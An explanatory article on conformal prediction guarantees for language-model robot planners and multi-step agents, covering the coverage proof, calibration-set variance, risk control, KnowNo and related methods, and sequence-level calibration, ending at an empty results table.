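# Conformal guarantees for language-model planners and multi-step agents

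## What does a conformal guarantee promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching error rates to a predictive model's outputs. It returns a set of answers rather than a single one, and the set contains the correct answer with a probability the user chooses beforehand, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the method starting in the late 1990s. It needs no assumption about how the model works or how good it is, so it suits large language models, whose confidence is often a poor guide to whether they are right. Researchers now apply it to language-model planners, which pick a robot's next action, and language-model agents, which carry out a task over many actions by calling tools such as a search engine, a file system or an email account.

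The guarantee has a short and complete proof, but it covers less than people tend to assume. Its basic form holds on average for one new case, under one assumption about where that case comes from. An agent, however, makes a long chain of decisions, each of which depends on the ones before.

### The procedure and its proof

Most applications use split conformal prediction, so called because it separates the data used to train the model from the data used to set the error rate. Suppose a language model must choose the next action from a short list and gives each candidate a probability. An engineer collects a calibration set of n past cases whose correct actions are known, and chooses α, the permitted rate of misses. The procedure then takes three steps.

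1. For each calibration case, compute the nonconformity score of the correct answer. This is a number that is higher the worse an answer fits the model's own prediction. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to that answer.
2. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
3. For a new case, score every candidate and keep those at or below the threshold. They make up the prediction set.

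With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rule gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.80, the set includes every candidate with a model probability of at least 0.20. For four candidate actions with probabilities 0.62, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, the set contains the first two, but if one action has a probability of 0.91, the set contains only that action.

Coverage is the event that the prediction set contains the correct answer, and miscoverage is the event that it does not. Proving that coverage has probability at least 90% here requires only one assumption, exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although they are not independent because each card dealt changes which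 cards remain.

The score of the new case's correct answer is unknown, but by exchangeability it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks when pooled with the 99 calibration scores. The prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when this score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. In that case at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is 90 or less, which has probability 90/100. For n calibration scores, the probability is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is never less than 1−α. Ties between scores can raise this probability but never lower it.

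*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets out this standard proof in full. The "+1" in the rule counts the new case itself. The paper also shows that, without ties, coverage exceeds the 1−α target by at most 1/(n+1), which caps it at 91% in the example.

### What a bad model costs

The guarantee does not depend on how good the model is. The model is used only to compute the scores, and any scoring rule works if the engineer fixes it without looking at the calibration cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that a threshold based on training-data scores would be too low, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data. If the model's probabilities are far too confident, the correct answers in the calibration set get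 high scores more often, so the threshold rises and the sets grow until they contain the correct answer at the promised rate.

A poor model therefore produces larger sets. If the scores are pure noise, each candidate passes the threshold with a probability of about 90%, so a set drawn from ten options contains about nine of them. The set meets the guarantee but rules out almost nothing. The robot planner KnowNo asks a person to choose whenever more than one action remains, so large sets make it ask constantly. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves that the guarantee holds even for an agent that never produces an acceptable answer, because a set that carries an abstention flag also counts as a success. Coverage alone is therefore no evidence that a planner is good, which has to be judged from the size of its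 sets or from how often it abstains or asks.

The conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability. People often call conformal prediction "distribution-free", but Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) warn in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* against reading this as robustness to change. The term means that the data may come from any distribution, provided it is the same one in calibration and use. If an engineer calibrates on one office's tasks and deploys in another, the theorem no longer applies, however many calibration cases there were.

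### An average over what?

The 90% in the example is a marginal guarantee, meaning it holds on average over new cases and over calibration sets. Coverage can still be below 90% for some kinds of cases or with a particular calibration set.

Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate the average over cases with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. Sets that always cover in the large group and never in the small one have 90% coverage overall. For an agent, the small group might be the rare tasks that involve payments. An engineer who can name the groups in advance can calibrate within each one separately, but needs enough data for each. The groups cannot be narrowed to single inputs, however. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that when no single input has a positive chance of recurring, a method with exact coverage for every individual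 input, whatever the distribution, would have to include each possible answer with probability at least 1−α. Sets that include wrong answers that often would be close to useless.

The average over calibration sets matters because an engineer normally has only one. Some calibration sets happen to contain too many easy cases and give a threshold that is too low, and the engineer then uses that threshold thousands of times. For independent cases and scores without ties, the long-run coverage that results from one fixed calibration set follows a known distribution:

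coverage ~ Beta(n+1−v, v), with v = ⌊(n+1)α⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is the target 90% and its standard deviation is three percentage points, so about one calibration set in a hundred gives coverage below 82%. With 1,000 calibration cases the spread shrinks, and Angelopoulos and Bates put typical coverage between 88% and 92%.

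To get a guarantee for the particular calibration set in hand, an engineer has to calibrate with a lower error rate than the target α. The engineer chooses a working error rate α̂ such that, with v = ⌊(n+1)α̂⌋, the δ-quantile of Beta(n+1−v, v) is at least 1−α. Then, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, coverage on new cases is at least 1−α. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used this version with n = 400 and δ = 0.01 in *Robots That Ask For Help*, the paper that introduced KnowNo.

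Suppose the target is 85% coverage. Calibrating at 15% error gives v = 60, and the 1% quantile of Beta(341, 60) is only about 81%. Nearly half of all calibration sets would fall short of 85%. Lowering v to 45 gives a quantile just under 85%, and v = 44 gives 85.1%. Since 44/401 is 0.11, the engineer must calibrate at about 11% error, which moves the threshold from the 341st smallest score to the 357th. The sets become somewhat larger, but coverage is at least 85% for 99 calibration sets in 100. Vovk also gives a cruder formula that needs no Beta table, α̂ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/2n). Here it gives 7.4% instead of 11%, so the exact calculation is well worth doing.

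### From missed answers to other losses

Coverage depends only on whether the correct answer is in the set, so every miss counts the same. Users often need to limit something else, such as the share of relevant items that a system leaves out, or the chance that an agent does damage before someone stops it. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended conformal guarantees to such quantities by bounding the expected value of a loss that the user defines.

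Take a gate that rates each action an agent proposes between 0 and 1 for risk and halts the run at the first rating above a threshold λ. A higher λ lets the agent go further, so the loss Lᵢ(λ) in calibration case i, here 1 if damage occurs before the halt and 0 if not, can only rise with λ. For any loss between 0 and 1 that behaves in this way, the rule is to choose the largest λ for which

(1 + L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / (n+1) ≤ α.

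If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The extra 1 stands for the new case, on the worst assumption about it. (It also means that no threshold can satisfy the rule when α is below 1/(n+1).)

The proof resembles the rank argument. If we also knew the new case's loss, we could choose the largest threshold, λ′, at which the average loss over all n+1 cases is at most α. The new case's loss is never more than 1, so the rule's threshold also meets this condition and therefore can't exceed λ′. Because loss rises with the threshold, the new case's loss under the rule is at most its loss at λ′. λ′ depends only on the collection of n+1 cases, not on their order, so by exchangeability the new case's expected loss at λ′ is the average over the collection, which is at most α.

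Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the correct answer is missing from the set and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold now has the opposite effect, giving a larger set and fewer misses, so one picks the smallest threshold that works. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, at most nine calibration cases may have a loss of 1, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score, as in the earlier example.

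Without the condition that the loss move in one direction as the threshold changes, the guarantee can fail badly. Angelopoulos, Bates and their coauthors constructed losses that go up and down with the threshold and for which the rule gives an expected loss close to the maximum, whatever α the user asked for. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains the failure by splitting the proof into two steps. A one-directional loss makes the chosen threshold stable when one more case joins the data, and that stability yields the bound. A user with any other kind of loss has to establish stability another way.

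### Steps, episodes and harm

So far a "case" has meant one of the n items in the calibration set. With agents, a case can be either a step or an episode. A step is one decision or action by the agent, together with its result, such as the text of a file or an error message. An episode is one complete run on one task, from the instruction to the end, and has T steps.

The steps within an episode are not exchangeable, so they should not be treated as separate cases, even though 400 episodes of 20 steps would supply 8,000 of them. Each action changes what the agent sees next. An agent that opens the wrong file sees different contents and may go on to do things that never came up during calibration. Swapping step 3 with step 17 would give a sequence that could hardly occur. Ren and colleagues gave this as the reason the basic method does not carry over to multi-step plans. Lin, Lan and colleagues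 (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, raise the same difficulty for agents in general and add that whether a step was correct may depend on how the task turns out.

Prinster and colleagues proved that conformal prediction extends in theory to any joint distribution with a density, exchangeable or not, if one weights each possible ordering of the data by its probability. The general version requires knowing the joint distribution and summing over a number of orderings that grows factorially with the number of data points. They derived workable versions for cases where an algorithm picks its next data point by a known rule and the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed. Nobody can write down the joint distribution for a language model browsing the web.

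Whole episodes are a more promising unit. If tasks come from one stable source and the same agent runs each one afresh, the episodes can be exchangeable however the steps within them depend on one another. The drawback is that n now counts episodes, so the 8,000 steps provide only 400 cases.

Harm also needs a definition, because a calibration procedure can only count what somebody has recorded. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) uses a harm ledger, which lists harmful event types that the engineer fixes in advance and records whether each occurred in an episode. Events outside the list do not count. In the paper's example, an agent reads a private certificate, copies a field from it into a note, and later emails the note outside the organization. The leak results from these steps together, so someone who judged the email without knowing about the earlier read could miss it.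 Once an event is recorded, it stays in the ledger even if the agent later repairs the damage. This keeps the loss moving in one direction, as risk control requires.

Under these definitions, a "90% guarantee" for an agent can refer to three different outcomes. The first is that a step is covered, meaning the correct action for that one decision is in the prediction set, though someone must still pick it out if the set holds several. The second is that an episode is covered, meaning the correct action is in the set at all T steps, so one miss in twenty steps leaves the episode uncovered. The third is that an episode passes without harm, meaning no event on the ledger occurs.

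None of these can replace another without further argument. If every episode has 50 steps and one episode in five contains a single harmful action, the harm rate is 0.4% per step and 20% per episode. A covered episode can still end in a leak if the person who labeled the email as the correct next action did not know what was in the note. An agent can also miss the correct action without harming anyone, for example by opening the wrong file and closing it again.

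## How does a robot planner decide when to ask for help?

The simplest use of these guarantees in robotics is for a single decision. A person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The instruction is ambiguous, and the metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. A language model choosing the next action may pick either bowl with high confidence. Ren and colleagues designed KnowNo to decide from the model's probabilities whether the robot should go ahead or ask for help.

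### Five options and a threshold

The language model first reads a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples. It then writes four candidate actions that differ in meaning, labeled A to D. The program adds a fifth, E, "an option not listed here", and gives the model all five as a multiple-choice question. The model assigns each letter a probability of being the next token (a word or part of a word), and the program uses this as the option's probability. An option's nonconformity score is one minus its probability, and the prediction set contains the options whose scores don't exceed the calibrated threshold. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the program asks a person to choose among them.

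The threshold in the earlier example kept options with a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.30 to the metal one, both remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. Labeling 400 such scenarios for calibration took about an hour and a half.

Other planners ask for help without this calibration. In *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026), a language model rates each navigation instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, for mentions of things that do not exist, and for contradictions with the map. The program executes the instruction if the weighted average of these ratings is at most 0.30, asks for clarification if it is above 0.30 but at most 0.70, and rejects the instruction if it is higher. Separate ceilings on the individual ratings prevent the average from hiding a very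 high one. The option to reject is useful because a robot asked to go to the piano in a home without one should refuse. But the researchers set the cut-offs themselves, so the method does not guarantee any particular error rate.

### Why letters instead of sentences

One could instead score each action by the probability of the whole sentence that describes it. A language model computes this as a product with one factor per token:

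p(sentence) = p(σ₁) × p(σ₂ | σ₁) × … × p(σₖ | σ₁, …, σₖ₋₁).

A sentence's score is the product of its token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so longer sentences tend to score lower regardless of meaning. If every token had a probability of 0.9, a five-token sentence would score 0.59 and a fifteen-token sentence would score 0.21.

Different wordings of the same action also cause trouble, because the model divides its probability between them. For example, "open the drawer and put the sponge inside" and "put the sponge in the drawer after opening it" describe the same action. Sampling many sentences and grouping them by meaning would solve this, but it requires many calls to the model. The multiple-choice format does roughly the same job with fewer calls, because the prompt requires the options to differ in meaning and the model answers with a single letter. Ren and colleagues got poor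 results when they calibrated directly on sentence probabilities.

A language model can favor some option letters regardless of the answers they label. GPT-3.5, for example, favored D and E over A and B. Like other flaws in a model, this bias makes the prediction sets larger but doesn't break the guarantee.

### From a covered answer to a completed task

Coverage only means that the correct option is somewhere in the set. To get from there to a completed task, assume that exactly one of the five options is correct. Three things can happen:

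- The set contains only the correct option, and the robot carries it out.
- The set contains the correct option and others. The robot asks, and the person picks the correct one.
- The set lacks the correct option, and the task fails.

Calibration limits the probability that the prediction set omits the correct option to α, so the robot completes the task with probability at least 1−α. KnowNo calibrates at the lower working error rate described earlier so that this guarantee holds for 99 in 100 calibration sets.

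The proof assumes that the person answers correctly when asked to pick from several options. If the correct option is E, the person must also supply the action that the model left out. If the robot asks in 67% of cases and the person answers 5% of the questions wrongly, the bound on failures rises by 0.67 × 0.05, or about 3.4 percentage points. The more often a robot asks, the more its success depends on the person. The proof also assumes that the text given to the model describes all the relevant objects and that the robot can physically carry out the chosen action.

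If the correct option is missing and several wrong ones remain, the person sees that none of them is right and halts the robot. If only one wrong option remains, the robot carries it out and nobody checks. The theorem bounds only the combined rate of these two failures. With α = 0.15, failures in 15% of cases could be all halts, all wrong actions, or a mix.

Some instructions have several right answers, as when a person asks for a cola and both Coke and Pepsi are on the counter. For these instructions, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable option with the highest probability, so the prediction set contains at least one acceptable option at the guaranteed rate. If both drinks are in the set, the robot still asks for help, even though either would do.

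### Help rates in the first experiments

The 2023 KnowNo experiments are still useful for comparing ways of deciding when to ask for help, although they mostly used Google's PaLM-2L, which newer models have long surpassed.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in a simulation where a robot arm moved colored blocks and bowls around a table. The instructions were vague about the object ("receptacle" for a bowl), the number ("a few blocks") or the position ("next to" a bowl, when the person had a particular side in mind). They ran 200 trials per method for each kind of vagueness, with α = 0.15. The main alternative, Simple Set, uses the model's raw probabilities, adding options from the most probable down until their total probability exceeds 1−α. KnowNo stayed closest to the 85% target overall. At equal success rates, it also needed less help than Simple Set, up to 24% less when instructions were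 more ambiguous.

Another competing method counted how often the model chose each option over 20 randomized prompts. It did well at lower target success rates but took twenty times as much computation. Sometimes none of the 20 prompts produced the correct option, so beyond a certain point, asking for more help no longer raised the success rate.

Mullen and Manocha (2024), who corresponded with Ren's team, report in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment* that the prompts in the tabletop test contained examples matched to the kind of vagueness being tested. This made the test easier than it looks, because a robot in someone's home would not have such matched examples.

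The kitchen experiment used a mobile robot with an arm, again with α = 0.15. To compare help rates fairly, Ren and colleagues adjusted Simple Set until its success rate in simulation matched KnowNo's. The last two rows below come from runs without the physical robot.

| Method | Model | Correct plans | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | PaLM-2L | 87% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Simple Set | PaLM-2L | 87% | 2.38 | 81% |
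| No help | PaLM-2L | 62% | – | 0% |
| KnowNo | PaLM-2L, instruction-tuned | 86% | 1.86 | 67% |
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 | 87% | 2.50 | 86% |

A plan counts as correct if the robot or the person chose the right action, even if the arm then failed to carry it out. GPT-3.5 met the target despite its bias toward certain letters, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. In another setup, the robot had two arms and the instructions never specified which arm should act. The robot asked for help in 92% of those cases, and 84% of plans were correct.

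Asking for help in two thirds of the kitchen cases raised the share of correct plans from 62% to 87%, but it is hard to tell from these figures how well KnowNo chose when to ask. If 67% of cases had been picked at random and sent to a person who could name any action, and the model had handled the rest alone, the expected success rate would also have been 87% (0.67 + 0.33 × 0.62). This comparison is harsh because KnowNo's person must halt the robot when the right option is missing from the set. How well KnowNo chose depends on how many failures were halts. The robot acted alone in 33% of cases, and 13% of all plans failed. If every failure was a halt, the robot was never wrong on its own. If none was, it was wrong in about four out of ten of the cases it handled alone, no better than the model without any help.

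### Training the model to leave one option

A user who wants fewer failures chooses a lower α and gets larger sets and more questions. Ren and colleagues show that KnowNo's sets are the smallest possible on average if the model's probabilities are exactly right. But the robot asks whenever more than one option remains, so small sets on average don't guarantee few questions. Two sets of two options lead to two questions, while a set of one and a set of three have the same average size but lead to only one. In practice, the instruction-tuned PaLM-2L produced far fewer sets of three or four options, which brought the average down from 2.22 to 1.86, but the help rate stayed at 67%.

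A planner can ask for help less often by tolerating larger prediction sets. In *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026), the navigation agent asks only when the set exceeds a size that the operator chooses. With a limit of two, the agent acts without asking even when two options remain. The completion proof then no longer holds, because the agent may choose the wrong action even when the correct one is in the set.

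*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) aims to control both the coverage rate and the rate of questions while keeping the prediction sets small, in a setting where the learner sees the correct answer only when it asks. A robot that keeps calibrating during use faces the same difficulty, because it often gets no label when it acts without asking.

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, changed the model itself. They fine-tuned it with a loss that penalizes sets of more than one action. Let p be the model's probability for the correct action, r its probability for the strongest wrong action, and c the lowest probability that gets an action into the set (one minus the threshold). For each training example the loss is

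−log p + w · 1[p ≥ c] · max(r − c, 0),

where 1[p ≥ c] equals 1 if the correct action is in the set and 0 otherwise, and w sets the weight of the penalty. The −log p term is the usual training loss, which raises the probability of the correct action. The penalty applies only when the set contains both the correct action and a wrong one. With c = 0.20, p = 0.55 and r = 0.30, it is 0.10w, and training reduces it by pushing the wrong action toward 0.20. With p = 0.10, the correct action is outside the set, so the penalty is zero and training concentrates on getting the answer right.

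In practice, a smooth curve replaces the jump from 0 to 1 because training needs a gradient. The program also recomputes the threshold c at intervals, since the right value changes as the model changes. After training, the engineer calibrates the model in the usual way, on fresh cases.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in BabyAI-Text, a simulated grid world that describes the scene in words. The planner used Gemma3-1B, a small model from Google, to choose among six actions, such as turning left or picking something up, and complete missions like putting a yellow ball next to a red key. They used 4,000 missions for training, 400 for calibration and 400 for testing. They calibrated on the worst step of each mission, as in the multi-step version of KnowNo.

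At a 95% target, the untrained model asked for help at every step because all six actions were always in the set. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the help rate to 12.7% of steps, and CoFineLLM, which adds a penalty, reduced it to 9.7%, so most of the improvement came from teaching the model the task. Even with CoFineLLM, the model asked for help at least once in half of the missions.

| Target | Help rate, ordinary fine-tuning | Help rate, CoFineLLM | Missions without a question, ordinary fine-tuning | Missions without a question, CoFineLLM |
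|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Wang and colleagues trained CoFineLLM once, for the 95% target, and then recalibrated it for the other targets. Its advantage is largest at 85% and nearly disappears at 96%, so the penalty helps least when the user wants high reliability. On 80 missions with new objects and a different grid, where the theorem does not apply, CoFineLLM asked for help in 6% of steps, compared with 11.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 98% of its plans were correct.

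Combining the two terms matters, because a loss without the −log p term, which other researchers had designed for image classifiers, left the help rate at 100%. The untrained model gave such extreme probabilities to wrong actions that changing its parameters hardly changed this loss, so training had almost no gradient to use.

### Scores that include what the robot can do

A letter's probability reflects how well its action fits the instruction, and it can be high for an impossible or dangerous action. An older planner, SayCan, combined the language model's score with a learned estimate of whether the action would succeed in the robot's current situation, as Lin and colleagues describe in their survey. Mullen and Manocha's planner, LAP, applies this idea to KnowNo's multiple-choice format by multiplying each option's probability by a feasibility score.

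The simplest of several such scores tried is 1 if every object in the proposed action is on the list of objects in the scene and 0 otherwise, which removes actions involving invented objects. Another is the probability the language model assigns to "True" when prompted on whether the action is "possible and safe". In the microwave example, this lowers the metal bowl's score enough to remove it, so the robot no longer has to ask.

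On the simulated tabletop tasks with GPT-4, the object check alone reduced the help rate from 30.1% to 8.9% at 60% success. On the kitchen tasks, where a person lifted the objects because the robot had no arm, the two scores together reduced it from 63% to 42% at 70% success. Mullen and Manocha got these figures by trying many thresholds and comparing help rates at equal success, so the figures have no conformal guarantee. Both success rates are below the 85% that KnowNo aimed for.

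An engineer could calibrate the combined score conformally, since the theorem holds for any scoring rule fixed in advance. The all-or-nothing object check would need care, because a correct action that it wrongly scores as zero gets the worst possible nonconformity score. If this happens in clearly more than a fraction α of the calibration cases, the threshold rises to its maximum and the prediction set includes every option.

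Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, added three estimates to the score: how clear the instruction is, how familiar the task is, and how likely the plan is to succeed. Small neural networks make these estimates from the language model's internal activations. To measure familiarity, they train one network on known tasks to imitate a second, randomly initialized network. If the imitation is poor on a task, that task is probably new. They evaluate the combined score on how well it ranks plans by actual success, and it also has no guaranteed error rate.

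*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) bases the planner's options on movements the robot can make. The robot's controller proposes ten movements, a learned simulator predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model describes those outcomes. The descriptions, plus "none of the above", become the multiple-choice options. If the prediction set contains only one outcome, the robot goes ahead. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person wants. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the correction. KnowNo has no such response because it assumes that the robot can carry out any action it chooses.

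The two methods also differ when several options are acceptable. KnowNo is designed to include at least one of them in the set, whereas Yuan and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable option with the lowest probability, so that the set contains them all. The robot then asks more questions but is less likely to guess at a preference that the person never stated.

To avoid needless questions, Yuan and colleagues improve the probabilities before calibrating, as does *Introspective Planning* (2024), which has the model write an explanation first. In their method the model lists what the person might have meant, estimates how likely each meaning is, and scores the options separately under each. The final probability of option y is

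P(y) = Σ P(y | meaning) × P(meaning | instruction),

summed over the possible meanings. Suppose a person wants a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and every movement the controller proposes ends at the right-hand hole. Scored directly, the right-hand hole gets almost all the probability. Once the model considers that the person may be left-handed, "none of the above" gets a substantial share.

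In tests with an 85% target, this scoring reached the target with fewer needless questions than the alternatives. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning often made the robot ask nearly every time. Each test had only 40 cases, so the measured coverage has a standard error of nearly six percentage points. In a task where the robot put a cup into one of two bins, the method needed a person to step in for 6% of the time steps, compared with 16% for a method that calls for help when several copies of the controller disagree.

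### Calibrating on finished tasks

KnowNo's proof assumes that the person helps accurately and the robot executes well, so that a covered answer leads to a completed task. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate directly on whether tasks succeed. Their robots use models that turn camera images and an instruction straight into movements, so there is no list of options to choose from. A small added network predicts how far the next movement will be from what an expert would do. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the expert takes over for that step.

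To choose the threshold, the researchers run every calibration task at every candidate value and count the failures. A statistical test removes the candidates whose true failure rate might exceed α, with a correction for testing many at once. From the rest, they choose the one with the fewest requests for help. They have to try each value because each intervention changes what happens next and may prevent later trouble, so a stricter threshold does not always mean more requests.

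These trial runs include the expert's mistakes, so the expert does not have to be perfect. However, the method needs many runs, and the expert in deployment has to be as good as the one in calibration.

Liu and colleagues tested three models on four groups of simulated tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO, with another trained model as the expert. The success rate reached the target in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task group and missed it by about one point in the other. They also compared their method with asking for help at random, which the KnowNo kitchen test did not do. One of the models averaged 62.8% success without help. Its average rose to 65.5% when the expert took over at random steps and to 72.0% when the expert took over equally often at steps the network picked, so most of the gain came from the choice of steps.

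A better score also reduced how often the robot needed help. When Liu and colleagues calibrated the same model using the spread of its own action probabilities, the expert had to act in 59% of steps instead of 49%, and success was slightly lower, at 70.2%. On long tasks, even the better score did not make up for a weak model. The target success rate was only 40%, and the robot reached 42.7% with the expert acting in two thirds of the steps.

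## Can one threshold cover a whole plan?

Most useful tasks take more than one decision. A robot putting away groceries repeatedly chooses an action and looks at the result, and one wrong choice can spoil the task. The steps of an episode are not exchangeable, so an engineer can't calibrate on them as if they were separate cases. In the multi-step version of KnowNo, Ren and colleagues instead calibrate on whole episodes, which they call sequence-level calibration. They reduce each calibration episode to a single number, compute one threshold from those numbers, and apply it at every step of a new episode.

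### One score per episode

Calibration uses n episodes in which someone has labeled the correct action at every step. An episode's nonconformity score is one minus the lowest probability that the model gave to the correct action at any step. An episode with nineteen easy steps and one hard step therefore gets the score of the hard step.

The rest of the procedure is the same as for a single decision. One minus the threshold gives c, the minimum probability an action needs to be included in the prediction set, and the same c applies at every step.

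Here are nine episodes of three steps each, with the probability that the model gave to the correct action. Suppose α is 20%.

| Episode | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Lowest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
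| 6 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The rule gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.70, and c is 0.30. At step 1 of a new episode, the model gives one action 0.80 and no other action more than 0.12, so the robot acts alone. At step 2, the two leading actions have 0.48 and 0.41, so both stay in the set and the robot asks. At step 3, only one action reaches 0.30, and the robot acts alone again. Over many such episodes, the correct action is in the set at all three steps at least 80% of the time.

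Pooling the 27 steps as separate cases would give a very different threshold. The rule would pick the 23rd smallest step score, 0.40, so c would be 0.60. Of the 27 correct actions in the table, 23 reach 0.60. But the four that fall short belong to four different episodes, so only five of the nine episodes have the correct action in the set at every step. Lin and colleagues point out more generally that better calibration of single steps does not guarantee calibration of the whole run.

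### Building the sets one step at a time

The robot has to act at step 1 before it knows what step 2 will look like, so it can't compute a set of whole plans in advance. It doesn't have to. Write pₜ(a) for the probability that the model gives to action a at step t. A plan a₁, …, a_T belongs to the sequence-level set if its lowest probability is at least c. But

min(p₁(a₁), …, p_T(a_T)) ≥ c exactly when pₜ(aₜ) ≥ c at every step t,

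and pₜ(aₜ) ≥ c is just the condition for aₜ to enter the set at step t. The sequence-level set therefore consists of all the plans one can make by taking one action from each step's set. In the new episode above, the three sets contain one, two and one actions, which makes two plans.

The rest of the proof is the rank argument from the single-decision case. If the episodes are exchangeable, so are their scores, because the same formula computes each episode's score. The new episode's score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1−α, and when it is, the correct action is in the set at every step. The proof doesn't multiply probabilities across steps, so the steps can depend on one another in any way. Episodes can also differ in length, as long as the mix of lengths is the same in calibration and use.

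The drawback is that one difficult step sets the score for the whole episode. Longer episodes have more chances to contain such a step, so c tends to fall as T grows, the sets get larger and the robot asks for help more often. Labeling also takes longer. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 multi-step episodes, more than twice as long as for 400 single decisions.

### What happens after a wrong action

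The argument so far does not account for how a mistake at one step changes the context at later steps. In the calibration data, the context at each step follows from correct actions at all earlier steps. In use, the robot's context at step 3 depends on what it actually did at steps 1 and 2, and if it made a mistake at either, step 3 may be unlike anything in the calibration set.

The guarantee still holds, which can be shown by comparing the real run of the new task with an ideal run in which the robot takes the correct action every time. The ideal run is exchangeable with the calibration episodes, so with probability at least 1−α the sets contain the correct action at all of its steps. Both runs start from the same context. If the set at step 1 contains the correct action, the robot takes it, either because it is the only one left or because the person picks it. The real run then reaches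 step 2 in the same context as the ideal run, and the same reasoning applies from there on. The world can be partly random, provided it responds to correct actions in the same way in calibration and in use. So whenever the sets contain the correct action at every step of the ideal run, the real run follows it to the end and the plan is correct.

If the sets don't cover the ideal run, there is a first step at which the correct action is missing. The actual and ideal runs are identical up to that step. Then the person halts the robot or the robot does something wrong, and the episode has failed. The allowance α already includes this failed episode, so later errors don't use up any more of it. Ren and colleagues handle this in their proof by going through the possible cases at each step. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses sequence-level calibration to translate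 instructions into logical formulas, explains more fully that as long as every earlier set contained the right answer, every prompt so far contains only right answers, just as in calibration.

After the first miss there is no guarantee. Suppose a robot sorts food by a person's tastes and puts the eggs in the wrong place. That action becomes part of the model's prompt, and the model may treat it as evidence of what the person likes. The robot could then make a confident mistake at every remaining step without asking. With α = 0.25, the theorem allows a quarter of episodes to go wrong, and it doesn't limit how many wrong actions they contain or how much damage those actions do. An episode also counts as a miss even if the robot later corrects its mistake.

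A wrong answer from the person also takes the real run off the ideal path. Even a correct answer can do so when several plans are acceptable. If the task is to pick up three blocks in any order, there are six correct plans. As with single decisions, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable action that the model ranks highest, and doing so at each step selects one of the six plans. The proof holds only if the person follows the same rule. If the model ranks the blue block higher and the person picks the yellow one, the answer is correct, but the run leaves the plan that the calibration covers. KnowNo therefore lists the options in order of probability and asks the person to choose the highest-ranked correct one, which most people would not expect to have to do.

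Yuan and colleagues want the set to contain every acceptable option, so they take the minimum over acceptable options as well as over steps. This makes the sets larger still, because one acceptable option to which the model assigns low probability can determine the score for the whole episode.

### Sorting food with a robot arm

Ren and colleagues tested multi-step KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items on a table. They simulated a person who likes healthy food such as eggs and fruit and dislikes donuts and candy. The prompt included only some of these preferences, so the model had to guess the rest or ask. They set a target success rate of 75% (α = 0.25) and ran each method for 50 trials. As in the kitchen test, they adjusted Simple Set to match KnowNo's success rate in simulation.

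| Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Average set size | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
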